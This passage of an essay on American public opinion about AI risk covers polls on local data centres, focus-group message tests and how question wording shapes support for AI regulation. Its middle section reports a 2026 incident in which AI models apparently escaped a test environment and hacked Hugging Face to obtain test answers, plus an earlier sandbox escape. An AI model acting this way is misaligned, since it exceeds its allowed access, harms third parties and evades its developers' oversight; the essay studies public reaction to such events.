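A data centre makes AI's energy use concrete in another way, by tying it to a particular place. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 US adults opposed new data centres in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. Support fell from 21% to 14%. The shift is the largest on any AI question in Annenberg's surveys.

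Americans' broader views hardly changed. The share expecting AI to affect the country negatively was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error, and 68% still said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Personal experience of AI also seemed to affect views on data centres less than views on AI's national impact. Of people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its national impact to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 64% of those non-users opposed a local data centre, as did 60% of heavy users.

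Other polls agree that opposition is widespread:

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May 2026 | Seven in ten oppose an AI data centre in their area, 48% strongly |
| POLITICO | October 2026 | 50% oppose data centres within three miles of home, up from 28% in January |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 2026 | 57% would oppose local construction |

The figures come from Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), the POLITICO Poll, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. They can't be read as a single trend because the answers depend partly on the alternatives each pollster offers. Only the changes within each of the Annenberg and POLITICO surveys are direct comparisons.

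The surveys can't establish that people turned against data centres because the harm is local, though they are consistent with that explanation. Data centres were near people's homes in the spring as well, so being local can't by itself explain a rise in opposition between spring and summer. Something else must have changed, which the pollsters didn't control. By the time the Annenberg results appeared, protesters had rallied in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Concern about AI's environmental impact had also grown over the year, according to a poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). People may have been reacting to new descriptions of data centres, to actual construction, or to politicians who had taken up the issue.

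Candidates' speeches could also be partly a result of the opposition to data centres, even if they added to it. Candidates rushed to take positions before the midterm elections in November, and they had good reason to do so once voters were already hostile. An experiment with random assignment would rule out this reverse effect.

Americans' answers about AI in general stayed stable, so the cause was probably specific to data centres and not a broader turn against AI. It need not have been the way data centres were described. Many people object to any large industrial building near their home, and might have reacted the same way to a warehouse or a power station. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist quoted in the POLITICO article, thinks people liked the promise of jobs at first and changed their minds as they learned about water and power use. That would be an effect of information, but it is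 one strategist's impression. In CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, few people said they knew a lot about data centres.

The rise did not lead to more demand for regulating AI, at least not within four months. Campaigners can't assume that anger about a local harm will lead to broader rules. Someone who opposes a data centre can get what they want from a planning board, without any law about how companies build or test AI.

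## When a model escaped its test in July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had left their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to do this. The incident gave people who warn about loss of control a precedent, which they can't invent the way they can invent a mechanism, a date or a victim.

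The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, pointed out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The incident is therefore a rough test of Slovic and colleagues' idea that people's worry about an accident depends less on the number of deaths than on what the accident reveals about future danger.

### One event, several descriptions

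Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. At that point it looked like a crime. *We Used AI to Catch the First Confirmed AI Agent Breach* (Gil, 2026) called it "AI-on-AI cybercrime", and Gizmodo illustrated the article with a picture of a hacker in a hoodie.

OpenAI's disclosure left journalists with no human hacker to blame, and they described the break-in differently. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) presented the model as the wrongdoer, while Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) treated the break-in as an accident. Both versions fit the facts, because the models acted without instructions and nobody at OpenAI wanted the result. Judging by Hou and colleagues' results, a phrase like "went rogue" probably mattered less than what an article said about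 the cause.

OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also presented it as a sign of cybersecurity risk. People who had long warned about loss of control thought it showed much more than that. Kahn and Forlini, in Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), quoted Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for safety, calling it a wake-up call. They also recalled that some experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Right-leaning publications took it seriously too. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported renewed calls for regulation, and Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026),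 written for the American Enterprise Institute, raised questions about governance.

Others blamed ordinary carelessness. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that test environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure", and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet. Sabin (2026) later reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* went furthest, blaming "a chain of poor human decisions" instead of a rogue AI.

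The two accounts are compatible, since a model can act against its developer's intentions *and* the developer can be careless. But the difference between them affects what the incident is a precedent for. OpenAI mostly failed to notice what its models were doing, which is different from being unable to stop them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Hugging Face stopped them once it detected them. If better locks and monitoring would have been enough, the incident is weak evidence about AI that nobody could contain. There is reason to doubt that they would have been, because an anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped before and that staff cannot patch everything a creative AI might try.

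OpenAI's description of the incident changed. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" to the world, Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company explains that it at first saw the break-in primarily as a security issue, but later concluded that the models were using misaligned strategies (ones that conflict with what their developers want) to solve hard tasks.

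Much of the AI industry used the incident in a different argument over open models, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face had investigated the attack with a Chinese open model because closed American ones kept refusing to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance within a week to build open security tools, and that many of them signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open models. Safety advocates drew nearly the opposite lesson, because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, users can sometimes strip out their safeguards, and nobody can recall them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban but wanted the government to test every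 sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed.

People who wanted mandatory testing, better security at AI companies, or protection for open models could therefore all use the same precedent. Similarly, supporters of a nuclear freeze and supporters of deterrence could both cite *The Day After*.

### Earlier precedents that faded

If a precedent were enough, some earlier incidents should have had a similar effect. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, lists several:

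- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its AI to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages and led to one sleepy congressional hearing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages.

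The Hugging Face incident drew a stronger official response. On 3 August, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data about the incident.

The Mexican attack did far more damage than the break-in at Hugging Face but got less attention. That fits the idea that people respond to what an accident reveals, because a criminal with a better tool is less surprising than a model that breaks into a company unprompted. But the Mythos escape also involved no criminal, and it got little attention too.

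The newsletter's author suspects that presentation made the difference. OpenAI announced its incident prominently and said that it mattered, whereas Anthropic put the Mythos escape in a 244-page technical document, and little-known security firms reported the Mexican case. This is plausible and fits the 22-word statement of 2023, which got attention because of who signed it. But four or five incidents are too few to confirm it, because they differ in many ways at once. The author also notes that OpenAI's model had found a previously unknown security flaw, which made its incident more serious than the ones Anthropic later found in its own records. Booth's article reports another difference, a corporate victim that had already gone to the police.

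The earlier incidents may also have made regulation more likely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI, told Kahn and Forlini that this incident might not have led to regulation in isolation, but that US regulators had now had several wake-up moments within months. If he is right, it is slightly misleading to ask why this incident had an effect and the others didn't, because the others contributed to that effect.

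All of this concerns officials, journalists and people who follow AI policy. Most members of the public seem to have missed the story.

### Two rounds of dial tests

Engagious, a messaging firm, provides the most direct evidence on whether the incident makes warnings of catastrophe more convincing. It also runs the monthly swing-voter focus groups that NPR's *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (2026) is based on. Engagious ran dial tests, in which members of a focus group rate a message moment by moment as they hear it. It tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, first on 28 and 29 July and then on 13 and 20 August.

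Engagious doesn't name a client in its summary of the results. But it calls the script favouring regulation "pro-safety" and the rival script the "opposition", and it presents its main finding as a compelling narrative for safety rules. So the client, if there was one, probably wanted such rules.

The pro-safety script began with familiar problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with six proposals:

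1. The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
2. AI companies must report incidents of concern.
3. Companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
4. The US restricts exports of AI chips more tightly.
5. States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
6. Citizens get more say over data centres.

In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

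For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed future catastrophes as fearmongering, and many were horrified. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. When Rethink Priorities had asked people why they disagreed with the extinction statement, a few said that the fear came from science fiction. In the Engagious round, science fiction seems to have helped people understand a real event.

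Engagious had planned to win the audience's trust by discussing present problems and then move on to catastrophe, which is close to the strategy Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. In the first round, this was not enough to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives, and Engagious says it had not foreseen needing a real example.

### What else changed between the rounds

Both rounds took place after OpenAI disclosed the incident. It had been public for a week when conservatives in the first round found catastrophe implausible, and most participants had never heard of it before their session. The tests therefore compare a script that mentioned the incident with one that did not, which is more useful for judging a message than comparing opinion before and after the event. Participants' unfamiliarity with the incident also suggests that a precedent can be in the news for weeks without reaching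 the people it might persuade.

Unfortunately, the incident was not the only change:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Science fiction | No open acknowledgement | The script admitted that the risk sounds like Hollywood |
| Effect on people | "AI is making people dumber" | "AI is dehumanizing" |
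| Time since the disclosure | About one week | Three to four weeks |

Removing the executives may have helped even without the incident. Kahn and Forlini note that many people suspect AI companies of using warnings as marketing, since a dangerous product sounds powerful. Anyone who suspects this has good reason to discount Altman's fears. Admitting that the risk sounds like a film could also have disarmed sceptics, and Engagious suggests that this line may be why participants mentioned so many films. The new argument about dehumanisation scored much better than the one it replaced among both conservatives and liberals, though the improvement was slightly larger among liberals. It could have made people more receptive to what followed.

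Engagious also doesn't report the number of participants or their scores. If each round included 50 conservatives, which would be a lot for two focus groups, and half of them found catastrophe plausible, the margin of error on the difference between the rounds would be about 20 percentage points. That calculation assumes people were assigned to the rounds at random, which they were not. Members of a focus group also hear one another, so a single horrified participant can influence the rest. The apparent effect could be real, but nobody can say how large it is.

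A survey experiment could separate the explanations by giving four random groups the same script with the executives, with the incident, with both or with neither. A second comparison could test whether it matters that the incident really happened. One group would read that a model broke into a company in July, and another would read the same story as something that experts fear could happen. Without this comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether the incident persuades people because it happened or only because it explains how an AI system could escape, which an invented story can also do.

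Ward's experiment is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because her team's most compelling story was an invented attack with a nerve agent. The two results may be compatible if a precedent matters most when the mechanism is hard to believe. People already accept that a terrorist might use a chemical weapon, but many don't believe that software would do something its makers never asked for. For them, a real case would remove an objection that vivid detail could not.

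It removes only that objection, though. Take the invented five-step route to extinction, with a 70% chance at each step. If the incident made one step certain, namely that AI systems will sometimes break out of the limits their developers set, the probability of the whole sequence would rise from 17% to

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

That is a substantial increase, but the models at Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test. Their behaviour is weaker evidence about whether a future system would try to harm people, or could defeat all of humanity if it did. Listeners who go from calling catastrophe far-fetched to calling it science fiction come true may be concluding more than the incident shows.

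### Support for safeguards without fear of catastrophe

In the first round, participants supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so conservatives' support for the safeguards didn't depend on the incident. This fits the national polls, in which more people favour safety standards than fear for human survival. It also fits the proposals themselves, since someone can want a say over a local data centre, or want to keep chips from China, without any opinion about rogue AI.

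So the second round changed belief much more clearly than policy support, which had little room to grow. After hearing about present and future risks, conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation, but as in the first round they preferred the specific proposals to "more regulation", partly because they distrust bureaucracy. Some conservative men also objected that American rules would not bind China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted whether the government would enforce the rules competently. A more frightening precedent does not resolve these doubts, and it could deepen the doubt about enforcement, since the incident happened at a company that was supposedly being careful.

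Engagious also tested a techno-optimistic script, which promised gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of the claims. But Engagious calls the script's arguments weak, so the result doesn't show whether the story of the incident would remain persuasive after people heard a good reply, for instance that OpenAI had been careless and should improve its security.

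### Public opinion before and after

Support for regulation was already high and probably rising before the disclosure. Two pollsters had each asked the same question twice:

| Share who say the government | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| is not doing enough to regulate the use of AI (Quinnipiac) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |

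Annenberg finished its second survey on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it is a good baseline. Hugging Face made its own announcement during the survey's last few days, but the attacker was still unknown then. Even among Republicans, 58% said the government had done too little, up from 53% in the spring.

The two rows can't be combined into one trend because the questions were worded differently. Annenberg offered "about the right amount" and "too much" as alternatives, while the Quinnipiac University Poll asked only whether the government was doing enough. Such differences can easily move a result by several points.

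Support for particular safeguards was higher still. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published eight days before the disclosure, found that 89% supported independent review before companies deploy such systems, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, but its figures are close to Verasight's. An incident cannot raise support much when it is already near 90%.

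Verasight found 89% support for independent review, and Quinnipiac's September poll found 86% support for independent safety standards. These similar figures don't show that the incident had no effect, because the polls asked different questions of different samples. The same problem applies to a poll reported in October in which, according to MediaPost, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. Its match with Quinnipiac's 74% from March is a coincidence, not evidence that opinion was stable.

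Only questions asked more than once can show a change, and even they could miss a real one. Annenberg estimated a rise of 2.5 points between its first two surveys, with a margin of error of almost 5 points. Comparing the individual answers of the 1,241 people it interviewed both times reduces the margin to just under 4 points. If a quarter of Americans heard about the incident and one in ten of those switched to saying the government does too little, the national figure would rise by 2.5 points, which neither method could distinguish from no change. Engagious's participants suggest that the share who heard about it may be close to a quarter.

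If polls showed a larger rise, it would be hard to tell what caused it. The share of people who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough grew by 5 points in 11 months, and at that pace it would have reached about 77% by September without any incident. Opposition to local data centres is a stronger example, because most of the growth that Annenberg measured must have happened before anyone had heard of the break-in. A pollster who compared January with October could easily attribute all of that growth to the incident.

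Later incidents further complicate the comparison. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records and found three similar incidents, and Meta disclosed another on 6 August. OpenAI's page on misaligned models has entries for July, August and September. A poll taken in the autumn would measure the effect of a series of incidents, and perhaps of growing familiarity with them, rather than of the first one alone.

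Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes how people who warn about AI were accused in September of being part of a paid influence operation, and argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified the attacks. These accusations could have offset some of the incident's effect, especially among conservatives, even if no single poll showed it.

The evidence on salience is a little clearer. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of 13 issues they said they cared about. The poll has no earlier result to compare with, so AI may have been even further behind the other issues before July. But two months after the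 incident, with several more in the news, few people were likely to base their vote on AI.

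## Describing the remedy: how the wording of a rule changes support for it

In the Engagious dial tests, people supported specific safeguards whether or not they feared catastrophe. They seem to have judged the rules partly on their merits, so how a campaigner describes the remedy could matter as much as how they describe the danger.

### Fear, hope and a regulator

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that AI is advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it escapes their control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

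| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Rose most after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Rose after all three. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the three did not differ significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Rose most after the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Rose slightly after the fearful and hopeful articles |

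Among readers of the fearful article, 9% gave the existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found the fearful article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect.

The results for the agency are harder to explain, because people who felt more afraid also supported it more. According to Roniger's analysis, the hopeful article did at least as well partly because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. For a pause, fear mattered more, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to stop development but may still want an agency to oversee it.

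The experiment's groups, of about 300 people each, were too small to show that hope wins more support for an agency than fear does. The confidence explanation has the same weakness as Ward's vividness explanation, because people who already liked regulation would probably also say it works. Roniger wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable, but acknowledges that they differed in more than emotion. The hopeful one described ways to reduce the risk, so the information may have mattered more than the hope. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that it is hard to draw solid recommendations from this study alone.

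### Whether people think the remedy will work

Roniger's finding about confidence fits an older theory of fear appeals, which are messages that frighten people in order to get them to act. According to Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), people first consider how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they consider the perceived efficacy of the proposed remedy. This consists of response efficacy, which is whether they believe the remedy works, and self-efficacy, which is whether they believe they can carry it out.

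People who think they can avert the threat try to control the danger, for instance by using sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. People who think they can't try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or getting angry at the message. In Witte's model, the size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy, their belief that they can avert it, determines which of the two responses they have. Once the threat outweighs perceived efficacy, a more frightening message makes people less likely to follow the advice.

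Witte illustrates both steps with real cases. In 1988 US authorities advised some 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in homes and cause lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they didn't feel threatened. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

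Extinction by AI would be a severe threat with no obvious remedy, so Witte's model predicts that many people will avoid thinking about it. *The Day After* similarly reduced viewers' faith in political action. But Witte developed the model mainly for health and environmental risks, where the remedy is often something people do for themselves. She counts angry protests by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, though such protests can also be how people get a law passed.

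Researchers have tested the theory many times, mostly on health. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (*Appealing to Fear*, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 27,372 participants and found that fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. Messages without a statement about efficacy worked less well than those with one but did not backfire, contrary to the strongest version of the theory. The results also count against the idea that people reject warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, since mentioning death did not change the effect of fear appeals in the ways terror management theory predicts.

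In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), fear appeals that said the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for those that did not mention whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no difference. This is mildly encouraging for people who warn about AI, since no individual can carry out the remedy alone. However, 80% of the messages were about health. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, which are probably the closest to AI policy, the average effect was only 0.06.

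Most of these studies also measured intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. That article found that adding a fear appeal to information about the tetanus vaccine made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

*Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence on government policies, combining 35 experiments with 30,858 participants. Evidence that a policy works raised support by 0.11 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 54%. In ten comparisons, nearly all from the same experiments, evidence that a policy fails or does harm lowered support by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 44%. Reynolds and colleagues rated 26 of the 35 experiments on effective policies as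 weak and none as strong, so the true effects could differ somewhat.

An effect of this size won't make an unpopular rule popular. The behaviour a rule is meant to change seems to affect support more than evidence that the rule works. In *Public support for policies to improve population and planetary health*, a later experiment with about 5,200 people, the targeted behaviour explained about 4% of the variation in support, while evidence of effectiveness explained about 1%.

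The evidence on efficacy is more limited for AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a 2023 national survey to model how Germans' opinions about AI relate to one another. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people considered policy adequate and on their political alignment. This model can't show whether changing someone's view of a policy would change their support for it.

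### Eight ways to ask about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports support for federal oversight of AI under eight wordings, from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute campaigns for regulation, but it published the full questions in *AI Toplines* (2026), so anyone can check how they differ. Respondents chose between two approaches in the first five wordings and supported or opposed a single proposal in the last three.

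| Proposal (and alternative, if any) | For | Against | Specific dangers in the question | Argument against oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails (or no regulation) | 78% | 8% | Bioweapons, AI evading human control | None |
| Focus on safety review (or on AI opportunity) | 69% | 19% | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, threats to infrastructure | Staying ahead of foreign competitors |
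| Safety review like that for new drugs (or light-touch oversight) | 68% | 20% | None | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Required review (or voluntary review) | 65% | 22% | None | None |
| Standards led by government (or by companies) | 62% | 24% | None | Companies understand the technology best |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Bad actors using AI as a weapon | Slower innovation, government control |
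| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | None | Red tape, slower innovation, government control |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | Government influence over companies, slower development |

Naming a danger doesn't seem to explain much of the range in support. Support averages 69% across the four questions that name specific dangers and 65% across the other four. Without the guardrails question, the first figure falls to 66%. The least popular wording mentions cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The comparison is rough because the proposals also differ, and people who answered in the published order had already read about those dangers when they reached the vaguer questions.

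The alternative offered probably matters more. When people chose between two approaches, support for oversight fell as the alternative included more protection. Support was highest when the alternative was no regulation and lowest when it was standards that companies would write and check themselves. Some of the differences between successive alternatives are too small to be reliable, but the 16-point gap between the highest and lowest support is hard to attribute to chance.

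The institute states that its central questions presented regulation together with the counterargument, but the question behind the 78% figure only describes the two options and gives no reason to oppose guardrails. The "no regulation" option would place all responsibility for illegal activity on users instead of the companies, which few people are likely to find attractive.

A strong objection seems to lower support even when the question mentions specific dangers. One question mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, but also included a warning that China might continue developing AI without restrictions. Only 55% wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards.

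### The option that is missing

The clearest wording effects come from questions in which the institute kept a proposal the same and changed only the alternative. One proposal was a ban on new data centres in the respondent's community:

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres with no AI-specific regulation | 57% | 21% | 22% |
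| Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The institute says it gave different versions of some questions to random groups (split samples), but it doesn't report the groups' sizes. Even if only a third of the sample answered each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points before weighting, so a 19-point fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The institute concludes that voters mainly oppose data centres without rules. This is plausible, but the guardrails in the question covered AI safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, but not electricity bills, water use or noise. Some people may have been more worried about AI than about the data centres themselves, while others may have been reassured by the word "guardrails" or preferred what sounded like a compromise.

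The effect was even larger for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. Campaigners on either side could therefore accurately cite whichever level of support for a ban, 63% or 21%, suited their case.

Someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation but reject it when the alternative is guardrails. People who give both answers need not be confused or have changed their minds. A forced choice measures support for a rule only in comparison with the alternative the pollster picked, whereas a legislature usually has more than two options.

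### Agreeing with a statement

Support in the survey was highest when the institute asked people to agree or disagree with a short statement:

- 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".
- 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and that Congress should address it.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

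This format encourages acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. None of the three statements came with an objection or an alternative. The second also combined two claims, so people who thought Congress should look into the risk but doubted it was serious had no answer that matched their view.

The off switch is easy to picture but vague as a policy. The institute describes three quite different ways to provide one: controls on specialised computer chips, the power to revoke access to a model, and the ability to cut a data centre's electricity or network connection. A person can agree that there should be an off switch without having any of these in mind. The 22-word statement on extinction also gained supporters by leaving out details they might have disagreed on.

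One way to check for acquiescence is to see whether people also agree with an opposing statement. For a January 2019 report, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked 2,000 Americans whether the US should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race. If people had seen these as rival policies, those who agreed with one would have tended to disagree with the other, but the correlation between the answers was only −0.05. Acquiescence could have hidden a stronger negative relationship, or people may think a country can sensibly do both. Either way, broad agreement with one policy wouldn't show that people reject the other.

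GovAI also found that some changes in wording make little difference. People were about equally likely to agree that a technology needs careful management when the statement was about AI, robots or both. Changing the time frame between 10, 20 and 50 years also didn't significantly change their answers on whether automation and AI would create or destroy jobs. This is only weak evidence that nearness in time doesn't matter, because about a quarter of people had no opinion and each version had only about 500 respondents.

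The number of undecided people also depends on whether a pollster offers "not sure" as an answer. In the June survey by Verasight, 89% of 1,690 US adults supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests, and 11% opposed it. That leaves nobody undecided. The AI Policy Institute's question about mandatory safety tests had 71% in favour, 13% against and 16% unsure. If the unsure are left out, support is

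71 / (71 + 13) ≈ 85%,

which is close to Verasight's figure, although the rules and the populations were slightly different.

Verasight's other results suggest that many of its respondents had not formed firm views. Eighty percent would let the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk". But when Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, only 49% chose the government, 16% chose the company and 35% were unsure. In the first question the risk has already been established, while the second leaves open who is right. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

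### How a conjoint experiment separates the parts of a rule

Someone who supports a proposal may like only one of its features. A conjoint experiment varies the features at random to measure how much each one affects support. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, and published the results in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026).

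They described proposals for regulating AI by three features:

- the aim (people's safety or technological innovation)
- who develops the rules (governments or technology firms)
- the level (national or international)

The three features had two options each, which gave eight possible proposals. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

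If someone prefers a national safety rule developed by a government to an international innovation rule developed by firms, that one choice doesn't show which feature they cared about. But the features vary at random, so safety proposals are national, and are developed by governments, as often as innovation proposals are. Any difference in how often people choose safety and innovation proposals across the 128,151 pairs must therefore come from the proposals' aim.

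People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Since they always chose one proposal from each pair, this means they chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. They also preferred governments over firms and international over national rules, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large.

This understates the preference for safety, because the two proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, where the aim couldn't affect the choice. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

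0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* ≈ 0.56,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.61. Safety won about six in ten direct contests with innovation. By the same calculation, governments won only about 53% of direct contests with firms.

That preference for safety is clear but much less lopsided than in the American polls, partly because people had to consider two other features at once and partly because the experiment covered countries with different views. The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and was not statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by firms, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

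The forced choice also removes one kind of acquiescence, since nobody can agree with both proposals. Chinese participants rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, which probably reflects how they use rating scales. In the forced choice, however, people favored whichever proposal came first, choosing it 56% of the time. This bias didn't distort the results, because each feature was equally common in both positions, but it suggests that some people had weak preferences or weren't reading carefully. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

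The experiment doesn't test whether a more detailed rule is more popular. Hardly anyone opposes the goal of "strengthening people's safety against AI harms", which doesn't specify what a company would have to do. A conjoint experiment could also vary how detailed the rule is, for example by comparing "safety tests" with tests by a named agency that could delay a release by six months.

### What the majorities are worth

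Wording alone doesn't explain the majorities. Six of the AI Policy Institute's eight questions on oversight included an argument against it, and at least 59% of respondents still supported oversight in each. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more, so low knowledge doesn't explain the support. Left–right ideology made no difference in their study, while political alignment did in the German model, perhaps because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology through attitudes to equality and the role of the state.

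The exact percentages are less reliable, and so are claims about particular groups. The institute states in a chart heading that every oversight measure it tested has more than 65% support among Republicans. But in the same survey, 62% of Republicans favoured required review, 61% favoured government-led standards and 49% favoured cooperation with other countries.

None of these questions measured what people would give up. "Slower innovation" doesn't specify how much slower, and the conjoint experiment had people rank safety against innovation without telling them how much of either they would gain or lose. Someone might support free safety tests but oppose tests that raised the price of a product they use every day. Pollsters have even more choice about which benefits and drawbacks to mention when they ask about a specific bill, as rival polls on a Californian bill showed.

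### A concrete threat or a concrete remedy

Describing a threat concretely means explaining what could go wrong, while describing a remedy concretely means explaining what a rule would require, whom it would apply to and how it would help. The two are easy to confuse because many messages include both. Roniger's hopeful article described a danger and ways to reduce it, and the AI Policy Institute's questions mentioned both guardrails and the bioweapons they would stop AI from making.

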